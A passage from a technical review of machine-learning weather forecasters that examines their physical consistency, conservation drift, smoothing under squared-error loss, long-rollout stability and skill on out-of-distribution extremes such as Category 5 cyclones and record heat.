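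Studies of the networks' internal features support the same conclusion. When MacMillan and Ouellette changed the strength of GraphCast's cyclone feature, the hurricanes it forecast changed coherently. Gu and Last tested features associated with convection and with low-level spin, both of which drive real cyclones. In seven rapidly strengthening storms, they reduced each feature to its usual level in calm weather. This cut the storms' predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for spin. Intervening on control features that fired about as often changed the predicted deepening by less than 0.1 hPa.

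Strengthening the features also improved the forecasts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the best results suggest. With the best setting for each storm, the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. When Gu and Last chose the setting using only the other six storms, as a forecaster would have to, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. The spin feature lowered the median error to 2.5 hPa, but a standard statistical correction lowered it to 2.3 hPa. All these errors are measured against ERA5, which overestimates the storms' minimum pressure by more than 40 hPa. The labels "convection" and "spin" also come from statistical association, so a feature might respond to something that usually accompanies the process it is named after.

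*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that rollouts from random noise each took their own course instead of collapsing into a stored sequence, which suggests that the networks do not simply copy the archive. However, a master's thesis at Indiana University, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), examined how waves grow in several models after a disturbance and found that most of the models produced at least one physically unrealistic feature.

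Hakim and Masanam's results conflict less with the spatial tests than they appear to. Hakim and Masanam placed their jet-stream disturbance over the North Pacific and their hurricane seeds in the Atlantic, regions where the archive contains many such storms. A network with a separate, correct rule for each region would pass there but fail if someone swapped the hemispheres. To tell whether Pangu-Weather has one set of dynamics or many local ones, researchers could repeat the four experiments in places where those storms never form but the physics would allow them, such as a warm ocean placed where the archive has only land.

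## Do their forecasts obey physical laws?

Researchers can check a forecast against physical laws without knowing how the network produced it, and they have done so for most of the well-known learned forecasters. Forecasts for the next few days mostly maintain the balances between wind, pressure and temperature. As forecasts get longer, many lose their small-scale features, slowly gain or lose air and water, or break down completely. A blurred forecast can look better balanced than the real atmosphere, so a good balance score can be misleading.

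### Pangu-Weather in 2023

By 2023, Pangu-Weather was beating ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, on many standard scores. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, compared its forecasts with ERA5 and with IFS forecasts to check whether they were also physically realistic.

Bonavita first compared power spectra, which measure how much waves of each length contribute to a field such as wind speed. Pangu-Weather's grid spacing is about 28 km, but its forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below roughly 500 to 700 km, and the shortfall grew during the first day. The IFS forecasts kept nearly the same spectrum at every lead time.

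He then separated the wind into its geostrophic part, which follows from the pressure field, and the remainder, called the ageostrophic wind. Both parts were too weak in Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but the ageostrophic part had weakened more. The wind was therefore too close to geostrophic balance, increasingly so at longer lead times. Because ageostrophic winds accompany rising and sinking air, Bonavita also used the conservation of mass to calculate the vertical motion that the forecast winds implied. It was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the version of the IFS used to produce ERA5, and about half as strong as in the newer, higher-resolution IFS.

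The weakness also showed up in individual storms. In forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, made five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather gave a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS gave 957 hPa, while the real storm reached 944 hPa. The figures for balance and vertical motion come from one learned model over a few days in September 2023, so they cannot show how common the fault was.

### Nine measures for five forecasters

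*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard set of nine measures. The paper applies them to ten-day forecasts, started on every day of 2020, from five models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi (another learned forecaster), the hybrid NeuralGCM, and HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's IFS.

Three of the measures concern conservation. For dry air, the researchers calculate the total mass

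M = ⟨p_s/g − W⟩

where p_s is the surface pressure, g is gravity and W is the water vapour above each square metre. The brackets mean a sum over the globe. They fit a straight line to M over the forecast and report its slope as a percentage of the starting mass per day. A model that conserves dry air scores zero.

Conservation of water and energy is harder to check, because the forecast archive lacks the evaporation, rainfall and radiation data needed to close their budgets. Kasteleyn and colleagues instead subtract the trend in ERA5 from the trend in the forecast. A score of zero means the model gained or lost water at the same rate as ERA5. Matching ERA5 is a weaker test than closing the budget.

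Three other measures use the spectrum of kinetic energy, the energy of the wind. The easiest to interpret is the effective resolution, the wavelength below which a forecast retains less than half of ERA5's energy. The other two compare the size and the shape of the whole spectrum with ERA5's.

The last three measures concern the vertical and horizontal structure of the atmosphere. For geostrophic balance, the researchers take the root-mean-square difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind. For hydrostatic balance, they compare the thickness of the layer between 850 and 500 hPa with the thickness implied by its temperature and moisture. The real atmosphere is not perfectly balanced either, so they subtract the same figures for ERA5, which leaves an excess imbalance that is ideally zero. The ninth measure concerns how quickly temperature falls with height, which all five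 models reproduced fairly well.

| After ten days | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | no data |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | no data |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.0101 | +0.0029 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | no data |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
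| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | −0.50 | +1.76 | +2.08 | +28.79 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −11.9 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −33.6 |

Relative to ERA5, Pangu-Weather lost almost 3% of the atmosphere's water in ten days and GraphCast gained almost 2%. Although HRES solves the equations of motion, it lost about 1%, and its energy drift was more than four times GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues explain that weather centres tune models like HRES for accurate short forecasts rather than for budgets that stay closed over long periods. The hybrid model, NeuralGCM, had the smallest water drift.

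HRES and NeuralGCM have effective resolutions of 112 km and 315 km, the finest their grids allow. GraphCast's effective resolution was 320 km after 12 hours and 1,127 km after ten days, by which time a feature the size of a typical storm front had lost much of its energy. But the ranking depends somewhat on the 50% threshold. If a model has to retain 90% of ERA5's energy, NeuralGCM's effective resolution after ten days is about 2,500 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,670 km.

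### ERA5's own budget errors

ERA5 does not conserve mass, water or energy exactly. When ECMWF corrects a short forecast with observations, it may add water vapour to the air without matching evaporation. According to *ACE2* (2024), which describes a learned climate model, ERA5's global water budget is off by as much as 0.5 mm a day at some time steps, compared with average rainfall of about 3 mm a day. The errors nearly cancel over time, leaving a net error of less than 0.005 mm a day. The mass of dry air, expressed as surface pressure, has fluctuated by about 10 Pa since 1979 and by up to 400 Pa in earlier decades, when there were fewer observations.

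ECMWF notes that ERA5's standard figures for energy and water transport contain numerical noise and are computed from winds that do not conserve mass. It offers a separate dataset with corrected winds. *Consistency and Homogeneity of Atmospheric Energy, Moisture, and Mass Budgets in ERA5* (2021) found that ERA5's budgets were better than those of the previous reanalysis, ERA-Interim, but that precipitation and evaporation were not consistent over time, especially in the late 1990s.

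A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore break the conservation laws too. But ERA5's errors look too small to explain the drifts in the table. The atmosphere holds about 25 mm of water, so Pangu-Weather's drift is a loss of roughly 0.07 mm a day, more than ten times ERA5's average error. GraphCast's loss of dry air reaches about 30 Pa in ten days, three times the fluctuations in ERA5 since 1979.

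NeuralGCM's dry-air score needs more caution. The forecast archive contains no surface pressure for this model, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. Nearly all of the calculated mass comes from surface pressure, so the score mainly describes ERA5. The same substitution barely changed HRES's ten-day drift, but HRES drifts very little anyway, so this test cannot show how much drift the substitution would hide in another model. NeuralGCM's water score is more reliable because surface pressure only marks the bottom of the lowest layer in that calculation.

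For models that supply only sea-level pressure, such as Pangu-Weather, the researchers estimated surface pressure with a standard formula. When they tested the formula on HRES, it added a false daily cycle that raised the 12-hour drift from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day. The effect had disappeared by day ten, so the long-range figures are more reliable than the short-range ones.

The choice of reference can also change a ranking. HRES forecasts contain more fine detail than ERA5, and a comparison with ERA5 counts the extra detail as an error. With ERA5 as the reference, HRES scored 0.67 and NeuralGCM 0.32 on the measure of the spectrum's size, where lower is better. With ECMWF's operational analyses as the reference, HRES scored 0.15 and NeuralGCM 0.35.

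### Why learned forecasts become blurred

The loss of fine detail follows from the way developers train these models. As the squared-error loss penalizes a misplaced storm twice, a network can lower its expected error by weakening the storm. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a storm of strength 1 will hit the forecast location with probability p, and will otherwise hit somewhere else. If the forecast shows a storm of strength a, the expected squared error is

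p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)(a² + 1) = 1 − 2pa + a²

Suppose a forecast shows a storm at a fraction a of its real strength, in a place the storm has probability p of hitting. The squared error is (1 − a)² if the storm hits there. If it goes elsewhere, the error is a² for the storm wrongly forecast plus 1 for the storm missed. The expected error is smallest when a = p. If the chance of a hit is 30%, the best forecast is a storm at 30% of its real strength, with an expected error of 0.91, compared with 1.0 for no storm and 1.4 for a full-strength storm.

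Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so the blurring begins at small scales and spreads to larger ones as the forecast goes on. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an intercomparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, shows that this depends strongly on training. It collected 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024 from each of the physics-based, learned and hybrid models that weather services are developing. By day ten, every learned model had too little kinetic energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km.

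The China Meteorological Administration trained its model on forecasts as long as ten days. Beyond day seven, that model had the lowest RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa, but its energy deficit already began at wavelengths of about 8,000 km. The German weather service trained its model only on single three-hour steps. That model kept the most energy of the learned models, partly because it had a finer grid and more detailed training data, but its errors grew faster. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues conclude that the Chinese model achieved its low error by suppressing scales it could not predict.

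Other losses reduce the blurring but usually increase RMSE. FourCastNet 3, for example, is trained on a loss that scores a whole ensemble of forecasts. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that the model's individual forecasts are sharper than those of earlier learned models but score worse at long lead times, because metrics such as RMSE favour blurry predictions. Forecasts can also gain too much energy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) tracked total kinetic energy in forecasts from several models and found that it fell in most models trained on squared error but rose in FourCastNet 3.

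### When a blurred forecast looks better balanced

Every learned model in the table had a smaller hydrostatic imbalance than ERA5, as did NeuralGCM. GraphCast's imbalance was 4.0 m²/s² below ERA5's after 12 hours and 19.5 m²/s² below after ten days, and its effective resolution worsened over the same period. The ten-day difference is equivalent to about 2 m in the thickness of a layer roughly 4 km deep. Kasteleyn and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the forecasts artificially balanced.

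The reason is that averaging preserves hydrostatic balance but reduces kinetic energy. Hydrostatic balance is very nearly a linear relationship, so the average of several balanced states is also balanced. Real states depart slightly from balance in different directions, and averaging cancels much of this. If the imbalance at some point would be +20 in one possible outcome and −20 in another, their average has none. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed. If the wind will blow at 10 m/s from either the west or the east, the average wind is zero and has no kinetic energy, although both possible winds do.

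A small balance residual therefore doesn't prove that a model's physics is good. FuXi had the smallest hydrostatic residual of the models compared, but its winds departed from geostrophic balance by nearly 29 m/s more than ERA5's did. It also produced too much energy at the finest scales, possibly because of artificial noise in the grid.

The two studies of Pangu-Weather seem to disagree about geostrophic balance. Bonavita found too little ageostrophic wind, while Kasteleyn and colleagues found slightly too much imbalance. This may be because Bonavita excluded latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator, and Kasteleyn and colleagues excluded only those within 10 degrees. The Coriolis parameter is small near the equator, so slight errors in pressure there produce large errors in the calculated geostrophic wind.

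Subtracting ERA5's imbalance can also miss errors, because two fields can have the same average imbalance in entirely different places. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with ERA5 point by point. It calculates 25 physical quantities from each, such as moisture convergence, and scores the differences from 0 to 100. Its test set contains 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rain events and landfalling tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. It measures each cyclone relative to the cyclone's own centre, so track errors do not count as structural errors.

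A forecast cannot score well on a point-by-point comparison merely by being smooth, but its score then depends partly on ordinary accuracy. The seven models' rankings by this score and by RMSE had a correlation of 0.89. By contrast, Kasteleyn and colleagues found that, across a year of Pangu-Weather forecasts, none of the measures of their own that they compared with RMSE accounted for more than about a fifth of its day-to-day variation. The first figure compares models and the second compares days, so they are not directly comparable. Even so, *ExtremePhysBench* seems mainly to test how accurately a model predicts derived quantities, while *PhysMetrics.Weather* tests something less closely tied to accuracy.

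The physics score of Wang and colleagues does add information in some cases. For the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were within 10% of each other on all 15 field errors, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. All six learned models also scored higher (36 to 46 points) than the US National Weather Service's physics-based model (27 points). This evidence is limited, because the learned models started from ERA5 and the researchers judged every model against ERA5. The physics-based model scored 30 when judged against its own analyses.

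Engelke, Gnecco and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing test for physicality in AI weather models*, propose a test that uses no explicit physical formulas. They run several learned models on the same state and treat unusually large disagreement between them as a sign that the state is unphysical. The method worked on a three-variable model of convection. However, such a test detects states that are unlike the training data, so it could also reject a physical state from a warmer climate.

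### Storms and the flow of energy

ECMWF has examined whether its own learned forecaster, the AIFS, still has these faults. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson et al., 2026) studies two severe North Atlantic storms, Éowyn in January 2025 and Amy in October 2025. The AIFS predicted the tracks and the broad shape of the fronts well, but it smoothed out sharp gradients, the storms' compact rotating cores and local peaks in the wind, and so underestimated the strongest winds. The ensemble version was more realistic but had some of the same weaknesses. The same group's ongoing work, which also uses Bonavita's ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind, finds systematic differences between learned and physics-based models, particularly where midlatitude weather is most active.

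The AIFS did better than the physics-based model in one case, forecasting temperature near the ground during long spells of high pressure in winter. Physics-based models have long had systematic errors in those conditions, so a model with less realistic storms can still give the better forecast.

Ensemble models largely solve the problem of missing energy, but a model can have a realistic amount of energy at each scale and still move energy between scales incorrectly. Theory predicts a net flow from smaller to larger scales in the large-scale atmosphere. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this flow by tracking how the energy at each scale changed over several days. The AIFS ensemble, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic energy spectra but did not reproduce the expected transfer. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM did,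 although it had too little energy at intermediate scales. All four also reproduced poorly the rapid early growth of tiny differences known as the butterfly effect.

These results come from one starting date in June 2021. The method measures the net change in energy at each scale, not the flow of energy between scales, and friction can also remove energy. The physics-based ensemble used as the reference starts with added small-scale noise, so some of its energy loss at those scales may be that noise dying away.

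### Forecasts that run for two years

A long rollout is a much harder test of a network than a ten-day forecast. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* reports two-year runs of eight models, with 2,920 six-hour steps in each run. It defines three kinds of failure: exponentially growing values (blow-up), loss of the seasons, and an unrealistic amount of small-scale energy.

Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and the small model DLESyM never blew up in the main runs. FourCastNet blew up after about ten days and GraphCast after roughly a year. In the AIFS, the height of the 500 hPa surface blew up near the poles after three weeks, while the surface wind stayed within bounds for the full two years. In both GraphCast and the AIFS, excess energy appeared first at small scales and then spread to larger ones.

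Pangu-Weather remained stable, but it lost the seasonal cycle in surface temperature after about four months and eventually settled into a state that no longer changed. The researchers think this is probably because the model does not receive the date.

A model could also stay stable by replaying weather it had memorized during training. To test this, the researchers took the states in year-long rollouts of Aurora and SFNO and searched ERA5 from 1979 to 2019 for the most similar states at the same time of year. They measured the distances to the closest match, d₁, and the second closest, d₂. If the model had copied a particular moment, d₁ would be much smaller than d₂, so they counted a ratio d₁/d₂ of 0.5 or less as memorization. The ratio stayed close to 1 throughout.

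This rules out copies of whole global states, but a network could still combine regional patterns from different years without lowering the ratio. The test also doesn't show whether a network relies on spurious correlations, since one that does can still produce weather that never occurred.

Another experiment in the same study shows more about what the models rely on. The researchers gave Aurora and the AIFS the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts had shifted from winter weather to temperatures typical of June. When the researchers replaced Aurora's starting weather with a picture of a cat, it produced realistic weather maps after about 50 steps.

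### What consistency reveals about spurious correlations

Physically consistent output does not show that a forecaster has learned the physics, and inconsistent output does not show that it has learned something spurious.

A network can produce physically inconsistent forecasts without having learned any spurious correlations. Even if it had the exact probability of every possible outcome, a network trained on squared error would forecast the average of those outcomes, which has too little kinetic energy. It would fail the spectral measures because of its loss, even though it had learned nothing false about the atmosphere. HRES, which has no learned network in place of its equations, also drifts in water and energy.

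In the other direction, a forecast can pass every check and still rest on a spurious correlation, as the two-input case showed.

The wrong-date experiment comes close to showing a spurious correlation in real forecasters. The date does affect the weather, through the angle of the Sun, but real snow and oceans would take weeks or months to respond to June sunshine. In Aurora's and the AIFS's forecasts they changed within days, which suggests that the models had learned what weather usually accompanies each date. In an ordinary forecast, the date and the starting weather agree, so relying on the date need not cause any physical inconsistency. The researchers could detect this reliance only because they changed the date and left the other inputs alone.

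## What happens when the weather is unlike the training data?

In the two-input case, the rule that relied on a by-product was the best one available until the link between the by-product and its cause broke. Real weather can break such links when a single event goes beyond anything in the archive, or when the climate moves away from the decades the archive covers. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Learned forecasters can lose accuracy under both, though less consistently than the first studies suggested. A loss of accuracy doesn't prove that a network relied on a spurious correlation, because a lack of extreme examples or the smoothing that squared error encourages can also cause it.

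### Removing the strongest cyclones from the archive

The most controlled test removes strong cyclones from the training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, researchers trained 25 copies of Nvidia's FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. They removed the cyclones by deleting every time step when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, along with the two six-hour steps before it. That threshold corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. They tested the networks on the 20 storms that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

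| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full archive | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter missing, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones missing worldwide (also a quarter of the data) | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones missing only in the western Pacific | Storms there strengthen, but less than with the full archive |
| Strong cyclones missing only in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthen, but less than with the full archive |

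For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa, the researchers' threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for five days. They also forecast weakening when the initial storm was stronger than any in their training data. They matched the other networks on global error, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones, so ordinary verification would not have revealed the fault.

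The missing storms made the difference. The random deletion shows that the amount of data was not the problem, and smoothing cannot explain the difference because all the networks trained on the same loss. How the missing storms had this effect is less clear. Deleting them created a false rule that no tropical low deepens past 988 hPa. This rule holds throughout the shortened archive and has no physical cause, so it is a spurious correlation. The networks may have learned it, or they may simply have lacked information about stronger storms, and their forecasts would look much the same either way.

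The shortened archive still contained many pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Unlike tropical cyclones, midlatitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

Strong cyclones in other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin still predicted that storms there would strengthen, and many of these forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as those trained on everything. But the western Pacific accounts for only about half of the strong cyclones in the archive and the North Atlantic for about 9%, so the networks still had many examples, and the experiment does not show how few would be enough.

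The researchers also checked a physical balance. In a cyclone, the pressure gradient should balance the rotation effect and the centrifugal force:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind around it and f the rotation term. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on the full archive could forecast Category 5 storms, yet they violated the balance about as badly as the networks trained without strong cyclones, which could not. The researchers conclude that the lack of examples was the main cause of the failure to forecast these storms, and that enforcing the balance might not help.

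These results all come from one fairly old forecaster, which the researchers chose partly because it took little compute to train. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a different kind of network, a rainfall generator. Its developers withheld 96 of the most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey, from the generator, and it still produced storms in the withheld range. However, they set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to work out from the weather that one is coming.

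### Learning from storms elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The country's highest total that day was 259.5 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how learned models forecast the event. They distinguish extrapolation, which is forecasting a stronger event than any in the training data, from translocation, which is applying what a network learned from a similar event in another region.

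*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. Sun and colleagues attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. This can work partly because many learned forecasting models scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a value that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary for the network.

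A network can carry over the behaviour of one kind of storm to a new region and still tie other parts of its forecast to location. Translocation can therefore be consistent with the spatial tests, in which learned forecasters did badly after researchers moved everything at once, including the coastlines and the Sun, to another part of the globe. The Dubai forecasts are evidence only against the extreme possibility that every rule a network learns is local.

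Events can also be unusual without being strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted their tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

A bias toward the usual pattern can also improve a forecast. In December 2022, a cold front over the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned forecasters predicted its timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they did not reproduce its extreme temperature gradients. Messori and colleagues report that the meteorologists who studied the case suspect the learned forecasters gave the front the typical speed of past fronts, which happened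 to be closer to its actual speed. If so, the better timing came from a bias that would cause an error for a front that really was slow.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of record heat, cold and wind over land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. A record is any value beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many of these, because each grid point and time counts separately.

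Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had lower errors than ECMWF's HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower RMSE at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The learned models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record, mainly because they increasingly underestimated how extreme the event was. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

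Zhang and colleagues say the learned forecasters behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The equations in a physics-based model contain no such limit.

### Why the comparison is disputed

Critics object that the learned forecasters in this test predict an average. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect average forecast falls short when researchers select cases because the outcome was extreme. A small calculation shows how this works. Write the departure of tomorrow's temperature from normal as

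Y = M + E

where M is the part that today's weather determines and E is the unpredictable rest, zero on average. The perfect average forecast is M. Suppose both parts follow bell curves and M accounts for 90% of the variance. On days when Y turns out to be 10 degrees, M is 9 degrees on average, and on days when Y is 15 degrees, M is 13.5. The shortfall grows with the size of the event, although this forecaster has no cap and no trouble extrapolating.

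However, the same calculation does not explain why HRES did better. A perfect physics-based run gives one possible outcome, M + E′, where E′ is a random departure unrelated to the real one. Its mean squared error is the average of

(E − E′)²

which equals the average of E² plus the average of E′². The error of the average forecast is only the average of E². This is true for any set of days, including days chosen because they broke a record. The average shortfall is the same for both forecasts. A perfect average would therefore beat a perfect single run even on the records, if both started from the same information.

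For temperature, the choice of reference data seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the learned forecasters against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with both references. On heat and cold records selected from ERA5, at a lead time of two days, all three learned forecasters had lower errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when scored against ECMWF's analyses. Neither dataset is neutral, because the learned forecasters were trained on ERA5, and HRES starts from the analyses.

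Zhang and colleagues had also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analyses, scoring them against the same analyses as HRES. HRES still performed better, but scoring against these analyses also favours HRES in the repeat comparison.

For wind, HRES still had the lower error on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. Averaging may be part of the reason. It weakens the forecast wind whenever the direction is uncertain, so a network's wind-speed forecast is not the perfect average in the calculation above.

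### The weighted potential CRPS

In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, proposed a score that puts average forecasts and single runs on the same footing. It builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the observed value y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

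F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less. 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the observed value y was z or less, and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If a forecast gives a single value with certainty, its score is the absolute error.

GraphCast and HRES give only single values, so Biegert and colleagues first turn each value into a distribution. At each grid point, they fit the distributions to the outcomes that followed the model's forecasts, requiring that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. If a model forecasts 34 °C whenever 38 °C follows, this step corrects the error, and the error doesn't worsen the model's score. The score is called "potential" because it measures how good a forecast could be after the best such correction.

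To concentrate on extremes, they integrate only over values above a threshold t:

∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Days without an extreme still count, so a forecaster that predicts too many extremes pays for its false alarms.

Biegert and colleagues used the score to compare forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES for 702 starting times in 2020. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose, even at record levels. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

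Zhang and colleagues' results therefore do not show that learned forecasts contain less information about coming extremes than HRES forecasts, and in most settings the learned forecasts contain more. But the new score doesn't measure whether learned models can forecast a value absent from their training data. Biegert and colleagues fit the correction on the same data that they score, so the data used to turn 34 °C into 38 °C already include the day that reached 38 °C. Nobody could have fitted the correction that way before the first such day. A warning service that used the raw forecasts would still get temperatures that are too low.

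### Ensembles and records

Using ensembles avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single run, because the learned and physics-based models then both forecast a range of outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble over land in 2022. The learned ensembles were WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and the newer WeatherNext 2. They tested the IFS ensemble both with and without a standard statistical correction.

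| Heat records in 2022 | IFS ensemble | IFS, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Share of records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. These figures use ECMWF's analyses as the reference. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score at some lead times. Many heat records appear in only one of the two datasets. ERA5 contained 622,799 in 2022 and the ECMWF analyses 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

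Readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, when most of the forecasts were for daytime. All the ensembles still missed many records. The record was higher than every member's forecast in 50–52% of cases for the learned ensembles and 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

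The record limits in this study come from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so some of the records may have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using limits from 1979 to 2021 for all four learned ensembles they tested. They also raised the limits in steps, using the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extreme as the unit. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it. The score was a version of the threshold-weighted CRPS that includes all days.

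These large improvements come mostly from days when no such record occurred. At two units beyond the record, the IFS ensemble forecast about eight times as many heat exceedances as ERA5 contained, so the learned ensembles scored better by giving fewer false alarms. Only 28 exceedances occurred at that level, and on those WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble. For cold, the improvement at the same level and lead time came from better forecasts of the extremes that did occur. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the IFS ensemble throughout.

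Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because they train on the same history. The evidence from 2022 does not support this for heat, at least relative to a physics-based ensemble. Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast records better, but they considered only peer-reviewed work, and almost all of the studies of records they found tested models trained on squared error. According to Physics World, Zhang's group is now testing ensembles too.

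### Why cyclones come out too weak

Learned forecasters also underestimate the strength of cyclones that have precedents. They predict cyclone tracks well because the track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which the archive covers thoroughly. Strength depends on a small core that smoothing weakens. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned forecasters matched the US physics-based model on the track but underestimated the low-level winds, which the physics-based model did not (Messori and colleagues). A 2026 case study by Dacre and colleagues also reports limitations in learned forecasts of extreme events, according to Wessel and colleagues.

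Errors in the archive contribute too, since ERA5's cyclones are weaker than real ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 cyclones. The operational models improved on the IFS ensemble by more near cyclones than globally. However, their storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength, even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. These are ensemble models, which smooth much less, so smoothing cannot fully explain the weak storms.

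The archive also affects how researchers judge the forecasts. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about cyclone intensity can reverse when researchers switch from ERA5 to best-track data, the record that forecasting agencies compile after each storm.

### Forecasts for past and future climates

A warmer climate changes the background conditions of every forecast. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, used early versions of AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to make forecasts starting from every day of three years. They chose 1955 to represent the pre-industrial climate, 2023 for the present, and 2049 from a detailed physics-based simulation for the future. The simulated 2049 is about 2.9 °C warmer than before industrialization and 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

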